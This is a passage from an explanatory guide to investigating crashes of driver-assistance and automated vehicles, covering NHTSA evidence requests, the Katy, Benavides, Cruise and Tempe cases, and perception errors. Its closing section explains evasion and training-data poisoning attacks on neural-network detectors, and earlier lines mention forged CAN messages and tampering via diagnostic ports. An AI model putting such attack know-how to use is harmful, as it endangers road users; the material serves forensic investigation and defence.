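With an end-to-end network, the object list has the same weakness as the driver's screen, because the steering may not depend on it.

### Alerts, software version and uploads

Alert logs help test whether a late takeover was the driver's fault. An alert ten seconds before impact usually gives the driver time to react, but one two-tenths of a second before does not. The investigator also has to know what the alert looked and sounded like at the time. NHTSA notes that in 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so the same log entry could refer to quite different warnings before and after that update.

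The software version determines which alerts the car could give and which program an engineer must use for a replay. The version should come from the car's records, not the owner's memory, because Tesla often updates the software remotely.

Cars also send data to their manufacturers, so a copy may survive a fire that destroys the original. But the upload can fail, so if Tesla has no data on a crash, that doesn't show that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was off. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla about outages in its data systems and about faulty communication modules that may have kept the company from learning of some crashes.

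### NHTSA's evidence list for nine FSD crashes

NHTSA's 2 July 2026 letter to Tesla (EA26002-01) is a good model for an evidence request. The agency wrote it for crashes in glare, fog and dust, but most of its requests would suit any crash in which FSD may have failed to perceive the road correctly.

NHTSA sets a window from 15 seconds before the crash until the crash is over. If FSD was engaged at any time in that window, Tesla must provide:

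- the exact time and place, the FSD version, the firmware and whether the car had certain updates
- EDR data, CAN logs and the police report
- video with and without annotations
- a simulated recreation of what the driver's screen would have shown
- renderings of the planned path that include relevant road users
- the number and type of alerts about poor visibility during the drive, and the time from the last one to the crash
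- the speed at impact
- any other data on vehicle control, driver engagement or the detection of objects and events.

One alert category covers alerts that the driver never saw. It would reveal any visibility problem that the software logged without telling the driver.

NHTSA also asks for metadata on every document, including its creation date, author and modification history. This helps separate records made at the time of the crash from material the company prepared later. The recreated screen and the path renderings are later material, since someone has to generate them from logs. An investigator should also ask for the underlying data and the version of the software that produced the images.

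Most private investigators can't compel a company to answer such a list, but NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A lawyer in a civil case can request similar records through the court, using the letter to identify data that Tesla is likely to hold.

### Extra evidence for a suspected attack

NHTSA's list assumes that nobody has interfered with the car or its data. An investigator who suspects an attack has to test that assumption and needs more evidence:

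| Extra evidence | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames as they left the camera, before compression | A pattern in the scene that ordinary video smears away | Interference with another sensor |
| The frames that reached the driving software | Replacement of the image inside the car, if they match the camera's frames | A fault or malicious change in the software itself |
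| Hashes of every recovered file | Changes to a file after the investigator copied it | Changes made earlier |
| Comparison of the installed software with the manufacturer's release | Someone altering the program in that car | A weakness already present in the release |
| Network, update and diagnostic-port logs | Some kinds of remote or physical access | Access by someone who also erased the logs |

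A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Investigators should therefore compute hashes as soon as they copy the data, so that they can detect any later changes. Comparing hashes is also a quick way to check whether the car was running the manufacturer's official release. But if someone had corrupted the driving model's training data, the official release would contain the problem and still pass this check.

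On many cars, investigators can't confirm from a CAN log which unit sent a message, so a forged steering command can look like a real one. They can look for messages at unusual intervals or two conflicting commands at nearly the same time. The IEEE group warned NHTSA that an outsider could use a car's diagnostic port to delete or copy the EDR's crash data.

### The full accelerator press in Katy, Texas

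On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police he had the self-driving software turned on. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* adds that local authorities initially reported the software was engaged.

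The car's data showed that the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the independent US crash investigator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

The driver was apparently right that FSD was on, but the records undermine the inference that the software accelerated the car. Engadget writes that the acceleration disabled FSD, which goes further than the NTSB's word "overrode". FSD can keep steering while a driver presses the accelerator, and the NTSB has not said what the steering was doing.

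The street ends at a junction where drivers must turn right, but the car went straight on. Even if FSD was still steering, it probably couldn't have made the turn. At 70 mph, a turn with a radius of 10 metres requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, or about 98 m/s², which is ten times gravity. Ordinary tyres can manage roughly one times gravity, so the failure to turn is poor evidence of a steering error.

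The pedal reading also doesn't show why the driver pressed so hard. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake or had a medical emergency. The NTSB calls its findings preliminary and has not yet determined the probable cause.

The Katy case is a reason to be cautious about a newer one. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this from the car's logs.

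Records from outside the car can also correct a first account. After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, police believed that nobody had been in the driver's seat. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reports that the owner's home security video showed him getting into the driver's seat. Investigators also tested a similar car at the crash site. They could switch on its adaptive cruise control, but automated steering was not available (NTSB, 2021).

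### Benavides v. Tesla

In Katy the data reached investigators within weeks. In *Benavides v. Tesla* the parties fought for years over whether it existed.

On 25 April 2019, a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, ran through a junction near Key Largo, Florida. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for his dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

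Soon after the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and data known as a collision snapshot. The copy on the car was no longer readily accessible, and Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had turned to an outside expert, a hacker known as greentheonly. He recovered the snapshot from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. The company denied deliberately hiding anything.

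The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead and still failed to prevent the crash. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame because he had overridden the car's speed control and was not watching the road. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and set compensatory damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. According to Digital Trends, a federal judge upheld the roughly $243 million verdict in February 2026.

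The pedal reading helped explain the car's speed, since McGee had his foot on the accelerator, but the jury could still consider whether Autopilot should have been usable on that road and whether it had done enough to keep him attentive. The verdict is about legal responsibility and doesn't establish a specific perception error.

Deleting a file often removes only the computer's reference to it, and the contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them. So an independent expert should copy the whole storage device before anyone restarts, repairs or updates the vehicle's computer.

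### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had detailed records of its worst crash from the start. The problem was what it told regulators about them.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, for about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph or slightly more.

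The car first hit the woman because she had suddenly landed in front of it. It then dragged her because its software misidentified her location and the type of collision. That was the clearest software failure, and an investigator who stopped the video at the first impact would miss it.

Several officials first heard an account that left out the dragging. Cruise's initial written report to NHTSA did not mention it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later found that connection problems had disrupted some of the showings, and that Cruise's staff had relied on the video to reveal the dragging and had not pointed it out.

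California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

Anyone writing an evidence request should ask for everything recorded until the car's final stop and for some time afterwards, because people can disagree about what period "the crash" covers. A company's written summary doesn't replace the recording, even if the company says it has shown the recording.

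### What outsiders learn from SGO reports

Most people never see a car's logs. The main public substitute is the set of crash reports that manufacturers file under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO).

For Level 2 systems, a report is due if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash was serious enough. Electrek (2026) lists the thresholds as a death, an injury, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist still counts, but a tow-away alone no longer appears to be enough for a Level 2 system, so whether such a crash had to be reported may depend on which version of the order applied that day.

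The SGO's 30-second window is twice as long as the one in EA26002-01, NHTSA's request to Tesla. If a driver switched FSD off 20 seconds before hitting someone, the crash could appear in the SGO data but fall outside that request.

Many of Tesla's reports list the system's status as "Verified Engaged", which means Tesla has confirmed through its own data that the system was active (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). NHTSA defines "engaged" so broadly that even the Katy crash could qualify, although the driver's foot had overridden the software.

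#### The missing fields

Tesla withholds the parts of its Level 2 reports that could best explain a crash. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that the company redacts the narrative in 99.9% of these reports, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

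Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers data on eight SGO incidents, argues that disclosure would help competitors by revealing how the company's software works, which data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. This argument is reasonable for withholding raw logs but much weaker for withholding the software version, which owners can read on their own screens. Tesla has also shown that it can publish narratives. Electrek reports that Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash reports in May 2026.

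Electrek tries to fill in redacted entries by matching them with press reports of fatal crashes. Its reporters convert the logged time to local time, compare the place and vehicle, and check that no other crash that month fits. By 15 October 2026 they had listed nine matches. None involved a pedestrian or cyclist, although one of the crashes killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio.

The matches show that driver assistance was involved in crashes that police had described without mentioning it, but they rarely show what went wrong. In October 2025, for example, two Teslas stopped on freeways in Florida and Arizona, and other vehicles hit them, killing both Tesla drivers. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* notes that the software may have braked for something that wasn't there. Alternatively, the drivers may have fallen asleep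 or become ill, causing the system to stop the car. Logs of the braking command and the driver alerts could probably distinguish between these explanations.

The speeds in the reports also need careful interpretation. Tesla's entry for a fatal crash in Clute, Texas, lists 104 mph with driver assistance engaged, which is faster than Tesla's systems normally drive by themselves. The driver may therefore have been pressing the accelerator, as in Katy. For a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026, the entry lists 37 mph. UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* relays Electrek's warning that this may not be the speed at which the car left the road. The same caution should apply to the 4 mph that Tesla logged for a 2025 crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, which Electrek interprets as a sign of a rolling stop.

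The reports do show which records to ask for. Tesla said it had vehicle data for Vineland but did not list video or EDR data. According to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*, Tesla said it had all three for a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, on 30 September 2026. A lawyer for the Naples passenger's family could therefore ask specifically for the video. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that the matching work had found more cases.

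#### Late and missing reports

A crash that is missing from the database may still have involved driver assistance. In October 2025 NHTSA began auditing Tesla's reporting and listed more than 100 reports that may have arrived late, some several months after the crash. Tesla had to file each report within one or five days of learning of the crash. In some cases Tesla said it had learned of the crash from the NTSB.

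A delay in reporting a crash can affect safety. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla did not report a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until late June 2024. The day after reporting it, Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that limits in how Tesla labelled its data may have led the company to under-report similar crashes.

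### What to preserve first

After emergency crews have made the car safe, evidence should be secured roughly in this order:

1. **The scene.** Photograph the road surface, markings, signs, litter and light from the height of the car's cameras. Collect any suspicious object and note exactly where it was. Rain or a road crew can remove the trigger within hours.
2. **The car's power and connections.** Stop anyone from driving, restarting or updating the car. Ask a specialist before disconnecting it: cutting the mobile connection prevents remote changes but may also interrupt an upload, and cutting power can erase temporary memory.
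3. **Dashcam storage and phones.** Remove or copy them before new recordings replace old ones. Keep the original files.
4. **Nearby cameras.** Ask homes, shops, buses and other drivers for video. Many systems overwrite it within days.
5. **The manufacturer's data.** Send a written preservation request immediately, even while the previous steps are under way. Name the raw and annotated video, CAN logs, object lists, planned path, alerts, software version and any collision snapshot. Cover the period from well before the crash until well after the final stop.
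6. **The driving computer.** Have an independent expert copy its entire storage and compute hashes. Don't leave the only copy with the manufacturer's service centre.
7. **The EDR.** Download it before anyone repairs the car. US law treats this data as the property of the owner or lessee, so others usually need consent, a court order or another legal exception.
8. **The car itself.** Keep it away from repairers and salvage yards until every side has examined the cameras, steering and wiring.
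9. **Public records.** Request the police file, including any data that the manufacturer supplied, and ask whether police received raw logs or only the company's interpretation. Save a dated copy of the SGO entry, because manufacturers can submit later versions.

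## Ordinary perception errors and the traces they leave

With the vehicle's records in hand, an investigator can look for the wrong estimate itself. It isn't enough that the car drove toward someone. The data should contain an error that accounts for the movement, and it should be an error that ordinary driving can produce. The common kinds leave different traces:

| Error | Typical trace in the records |
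|---|---|
| Missed person | Visible in the raw video, absent from the object list for a second or more |
| Unstable classification | The label keeps changing while the position moves smoothly, and speed or heading resets at each change |
| Wrong position or speed | The person is in the object list but in a different place from the video or another sensor |
| Mispredicted motion | Each position is right, but the forecasts keep missing where the person goes next |
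| Degraded camera | Washed-out or grey frames, many objects lost at once, and a late alert or none |
| Correct reading that the planner doesn't use | The right object or sign, with a path or speed that ignores it |

### People the software misses

A camera-based detector depends on contrast and shape. A person in dark clothes at night contrasts little with the road behind them, and a parked van can hide all of a pedestrian but the head. Someone bending down or pushing a loaded bicycle may look unlike most of the people in the training images.

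Small size delays detection. A person of height *H* at distance *d* is about *fH*/*d* pixels tall in the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With an illustrative *f* of 1,200, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 51 pixels tall at 40 metres. A child of 1.1 metres is only 33 pixels tall at that distance and reaches 51 when the car is 26 metres away. If the detector needs 51 pixels, a car travelling at 30 mph detects the child about a second later than the adult.

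When the object list shows a person only some of the time, the longest gap matters more than the share of frames with a detection. Suppose a detector working at 10 frames a second finds a cyclist in 90 of 100 frames. Ten scattered misses probably do no harm, but ten in a row leave the cyclist out for a full second, long enough for some trackers to delete them. For this reason, Sadeghi and colleagues added a second score to their simulation study, based half on a standard detection score and half on a penalty for the longest unbroken miss. An investigator can look for long misses in a crash log by listing each gap and its length.

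Tests with dummies show which people are hard to detect, though most involve automatic emergency braking rather than FSD. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars. At 20 mph they hit a child-sized dummy darting out from between parked cars in 89% of runs, and AAA found the systems ineffective at night. In AAA's 2022 tests, three cars with Level 2 systems hit a dummy cyclist crossing their path in 5 of 15 runs but never hit one riding ahead of them in the same direction.

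Clothing that helps human drivers see a pedestrian can make that person harder for software to detect. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, published night tests in which three cars approached an adult dummy in various outfits. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, while a Subaru Forester hit it once. Reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothing made detection harder for the Honda and the Mazda. The Subaru's result suggests that the problem lay in particular systems and that better ones could handle the same scene.

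The evidence on age is stronger than the evidence on skin tone. Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images for *Bias Behind the Wheel* and found that the proportion of undetected children was 20.14% higher than that of adults. A 2023 version of the study also reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 7.52%, but the revised abstract omits that figure and focuses on age. Because the study tested detectors on single images, it can't show how often a complete car, with a tracker and several seconds of video, would fail to brake.

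### Wrong positions and wrong forecasts

The software can detect a person and still put them in the wrong place. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly. One simple way to estimate it uses the point where a person's feet meet the road:

*d* = *hf* / *y*

Here *h* is the height of the camera above the road and *y* is the number of pixels between the horizon and the feet. An error of one pixel in *y* changes the estimated distance by about *d*²/(*hf*). With a camera 1.4 metres above the road and the same focal length as before, the change is 0.24 metres for a person 20 metres away and 2.1 metres for one 60 metres away.

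The error affects speed estimates more. If it shifts by one pixel between two estimates half a second apart, the person at 60 metres seems to move at an extra 4.3 metres per second, which is close to a cyclist's speed. Real systems do better because they average over many frames and use other cues, but the geometry means that errors should still grow with distance and shrink as the car approaches. A bump in the road or a badly aligned camera also shifts every object in view in the same direction, which helps to identify the cause.

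To check for mispredicted motion, an investigator can compare each stored forecast with where the person actually was one, two and three seconds later. If the detected positions were right but the forecasts were wrong, the fault is in a stage after detection.

### Second by second: the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and Uber's automated driving system was in control while an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the most detailed public record of a perception failure that killed a pedestrian:

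| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other (lidar) | Static, no motion history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Static, history lost |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and travelling along the left lane |
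| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Static, history lost |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown is planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | – | The operator takes the wheel |

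The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still roughly 108 metres away and had ample room to stop. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the dashcam video suggests. Herzberg becomes visible on the video only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer who had only the video would probably blame the darkness.

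Whenever Uber's software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing track of how she was moving. Its forecast went back to "static" even though she was walking steadily toward the car's lane.

A stable label alone wouldn't have been enough. The label held briefly at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, but the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to pass on her right, the side she was walking toward.

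#### The delay before braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

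A rough calculation shows how much this delay mattered. If braking builds up at rate *j* to a maximum of *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* needs a stopping distance of

*D* = *vt* − *jt*³/6 + (*v* − *jt*²/2)² / (2*a*), where *t* = *a*/*j*

With Uber's limits and a speed of 44.6 mph, *D* is about 42 metres. The logged speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, so a correct forecast at that moment would still have let it stop in time without exceeding those limits.

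At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Braking at once within the limits would have reduced the impact speed to around 35 mph, instead of the actual 39. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, which left almost no distance for the brakes to reach full force. The one-second delay was therefore most harmful in combination with the braking limits. Without those limits, an immediate response might have made the collision much milder.

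Before the alert, the car slowed from 44.7 to 40.5 mph for a right turn on its planned route. In the log, this slowing can be mistaken for a late reaction to Herzberg.

#### Why the log points to design faults

Every wrong forecast in the log follows from a rule that Uber had written into the software, and no row of the table requires an attack to explain it. The changing labels erased Herzberg's motion history, the lane assumption made the software predict the wrong direction for her, and the emergency rule delayed braking.

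Radar and lidar both detected something where Herzberg was, which also supports this reading. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but this is weak evidence on its own because a well-made false input might not trigger a fault code. The NTSB also found that the vehicle movements recorded by the Volvo's factory modules were consistent with Uber's data, which makes log tampering less likely.

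Changing the design also appears to change the outcome. Uber revised its software to keep an object's motion history after its label changes, and claimed to the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Volvo simulated its factory braking system, which Uber had switched off while its own software was driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, though, so the simulations are better evidence about the braking logic than about detection in the dark.

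The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, not the software. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The software's errors and the operator's inattention were both necessary for the crash to happen as it did.

### Glare, fog and dust: NHTSA's findings on FSD

In Tempe, the software made a bad forecast from usable data. Glare or dust on a camera causes a failure at an earlier stage, because it removes information before the software can interpret it. Good software may still detect that its view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

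NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla on FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a deeper stage of the investigation. By then it had counted nine crashes and added newer model years, which raised the number of vehicles covered from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

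One of the nine killed a pedestrian in Arizona on 28 November 2023. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the victim, a 71-year-old woman, had stopped to help at an earlier crash on Interstate 17 and that low sun was shining toward the Tesla's cameras. Chen (2026) reports in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* that the company settled the resulting lawsuit. The settlement does not establish what the software had detected before the car hit her.

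In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. From Tesla's answers, the agency also learned of other crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The agency is concerned about both the original system for detecting poor visibility and the updated one.

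The alleged defect in FSD is a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not found that FSD generally fails to detect pedestrians. Its definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car's own equipment can overcome, such as ordinary darkness with the headlights on or rain with the wipers running, so it probably wouldn't cover a crash like the one in Tempe.

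Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. By the same estimate, the update would not clearly have helped in the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla released the update or which cars received it. In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras, and the agency is now asking for the tests behind that claim.

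The count of nine is probably a minimum, because NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data labelling led to under-reporting. NHTSA's opening file for EA26002 lists no consumer complaints, but this is weak evidence that drivers had no trouble, since a driver who got no warning may not know that glare had affected the software.

The engineering analysis will also cover six more recent incidents. The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026, which gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. The letter divides the warning time into three parts: how long the software takes to recognise the fog or glare, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before FSD hands over control. A log of these times could show whether the software recognised the problem late or recognised it but did not alert the driver.

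Warnings involve the same trade-off that led Uber to suppress braking. If engineers lower the threshold for an alert, drivers get earlier warnings but also more false ones, which they may learn to ignore. NHTSA asks Tesla for the threshold and for counts of correct and false alarms, because a missed warning may result from a deliberate choice of threshold.

When a camera is degraded, the records usually show the effect across a whole region of the image. Lane lines, vehicles and people fade together and return together when the car leaves the glare or dust. If a single pedestrian disappears from the list of detected objects while everything around them stays sharp, glare is an unlikely cause.

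### Signs the software reads but doesn't obey

The Belgian road tests in July 2026, presented in Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), show a different kind of failure. Johanna.be is a non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, so it has a point of view, but it published annotated videos that others can check.

The group drove about 400 kilometres with FSD between the afternoon of 20 July and the morning of 22 July, mostly to test it in 30 km/h zones, residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, and cycle streets. According to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, the testers used the standard driving mode and turned off the setting that lets the car exceed the limit by a chosen margin.

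| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in the Brussels region | Over the limit on 55% of stretches, averaging 44 km/h on those stretches |
| The same zones in free-flowing traffic | Over the limit on 59%, averaging about 46 km/h |
| Residential zones (20 km/h) | Over the limit in 42% of cases, averaging 26 km/h |
| Six cycle streets (30 km/h, no overtaking of cyclists) | Correct limit shown in none; repeated attempts to overtake |

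The samples for the last two rows are small. Jalopnik gives the residential result as 5 zones out of 12. If the zones are treated as independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The result for 30 km/h zones is harder to dismiss because the error on the screen was consistent.

On about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, the screen showed the wrong limit. Often the car had read the "Zone 30" sign correctly and displayed it, but a few seconds later, without passing another sign, it showed 50 km/h and adjusted its speed to match. Autoblog.nl reports that the sign-recognition system of a Citroën C3 read all the signs correctly on the same stretches, so the signs were legible.

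So the camera and the sign reader worked, and the error came afterwards. The software may have applied the sign only to the next stretch of road, whereas a zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone. Or map data may have overridden the sign. Either would explain why the car read the sign and then drove too fast, but the tests can't show which happened.

The speed limit shown on the screen also predicts the car's speed imperfectly. If the screen showed the wrong limit on about 90% of stretches and the car sped on 55%, then on at least 35% the car stayed within the legal limit while displaying the wrong one. Slow traffic could explain many of these cases. A wrong number on the screen therefore doesn't always mean the car was speeding, but Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, comes close to assuming it does by describing the car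 as cruising through the zones at 50.

On the cycle streets, the software had evidently detected the cyclists, since it tried to overtake them, but it lacked the rule that cars may not do so. Elsewhere it drove cautiously around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. The illegal overtaking was more likely an error in applying the road rules, though an investigator who saw only a clip of it might suspect that the car had failed to detect the cyclist.

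In an Australian trial, University of Queensland researchers (2026) drove with FSD for 100 days and had to intervene in more than 90% of cases involving time-restricted speed limits, such as school zones. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening because it had detected the sign but did not apply the time restriction.

Johanna.be published its results on 24 September 2026. Tesla did not respond to Reuters about the results, but earlier in September it had released a study in which it claimed that its cars match the surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. The Flemish transport ministry called FSD a learning system and said the driver remained fully responsible, The Straits Times reports. In these reports, neither Tesla nor the ministry disputed that the car displayed 50 after reading 30.

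### Perception errors in an end-to-end network

The Tempe log is easy to interpret because Uber's software had separate stages. An engineer could correct the wrong label in the recorded scene and rerun the planner. If the car then braked, the label was the problem.

In the notation used earlier, a modular car computes its action as *a* = π(*f*(*s*)), and an engineer can inspect or replace *f*(*s*), the estimate that perception passes to planning. An end-to-end network computes *a* = *F*(*s*) directly, so correcting the list of objects on the driver's screen may not change the steering.

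An engineer can still test such a network by editing the recorded frames and replaying the drive. If removing the cyclist leaves the planned path unchanged, the cyclist had no influence on it. If brightening the cyclist or removing the glare makes the car steer clear, poor visibility probably caused the failure.

These tests identify what the output depends on, but they don't fully separate perception from planning. If the planned path doesn't account for the cyclist, the network could have failed to detect them, or it could have detected them but learned too little about keeping its distance. The editing can also affect the result, because a badly erased cyclist leaves a smear that never occurs on a real road, and the network may react to the smear. Replays with small variations, such as several ways of filling the gap, make the result more trustworthy.

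Outside investigators also face a practical difficulty because only Tesla can run the exact version of its network. Investigators who attribute a recent Tesla crash to "perception error" should therefore explain what test supports the phrase. Often the evidence supports only the more modest claim that the car's path did not change in response to a clearly visible cyclist.

Some parts of FSD are easier to examine than others. NHTSA's letter refers to two versions of a "vision failsafe", which classifies whether visibility has become too poor. The agency requests the training examples, the threshold and the error counts for each. Engineers can measure the errors of a classifier that has its own yes-or-no output, even if the network that steers the car remains opaque. A failure to warn may therefore be easier to prove than a failure to detect.

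### Recurrence

Ordinary perception errors tend to recur across places and vehicles, and recurrence where nobody has placed anything on the road is the most useful sign of one. If the software misreads a tar seam under low sun, for example, other cars with the same version should misread similar seams in similar light.

In the University of Queensland trial, the car began weaving from side to side almost every time it approached a small bridge. That recurrence rules out a passing reflection or a momentary sensor fault, but not something fixed to the bridge, whether by accident or on purpose. The next step would be to drive the car over similar bridges and send a second car over this one. The Belgian speed-limit error is more clearly an ordinary perception error because it appeared on many separate streets, which nobody is likely to have tampered with one by one.

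The FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust involve different cars and places too. But NHTSA selected them because visibility was poor, which partly explains their similarity. To show that glare raises the risk, someone would have to compare crash rates with and without it. Tesla says its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather or lighting, so its published figures can't show whether glare raises the risk.

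Failing to reproduce an error is weaker evidence than it looks. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each pass, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure happens on 5% of passes, 20 test passes have only a 64% chance of reproducing it, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. The tests also have to match the original conditions, because even a hundred passes at noon could reveal very little about a crash that happened at sunset.

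Rare combinations of circumstances are the hardest cases. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. A person pushing a bicycle across the road in front of the car, away from a crosswalk, must have been uncommon on those drives. When the scene that triggers an error is that unusual, replaying the recorded data is a better test than waiting for the scene to recur.

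## Deliberate fooling and the traces it leaves

A car that fails once and never again may have encountered a rare scene, or one that somebody arranged to fool it. Researchers have published many ways to arrange such a scene, but they tested most of them on a single model or in a simulator and only a few on commercial cars, so the fact that an attack has been published doesn't mean it could have caused a given crash.

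### How a pattern changes a network's output

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call the use of an adversarial input an evasion attack, because the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data so that the trained model makes a chosen mistake whenever a certain object appears.

Neural networks are open to such attacks because they add up the effects of a huge number of pixels. For small changes to an image, the score that a detector gives to "pedestrian" behaves roughly like a weighted sum:

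change in score ≈ *w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ + … + *w*ₙδₙ

Each δ is the change in one pixel's brightness, and each *w* is that pixel's weight. Suppose the weights are about the same size, some positive and some negative, and each pixel can change only slightly. Random speckle raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so the effects mostly cancel and the total grows only with √*n*. An attacker who knows the weights can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that every change moves the score in the same direction, and the total grows with *n*. In an image of 100,000 pixels, the attacker's pattern moves the score about 316 times as far as random speckle of the same strength.

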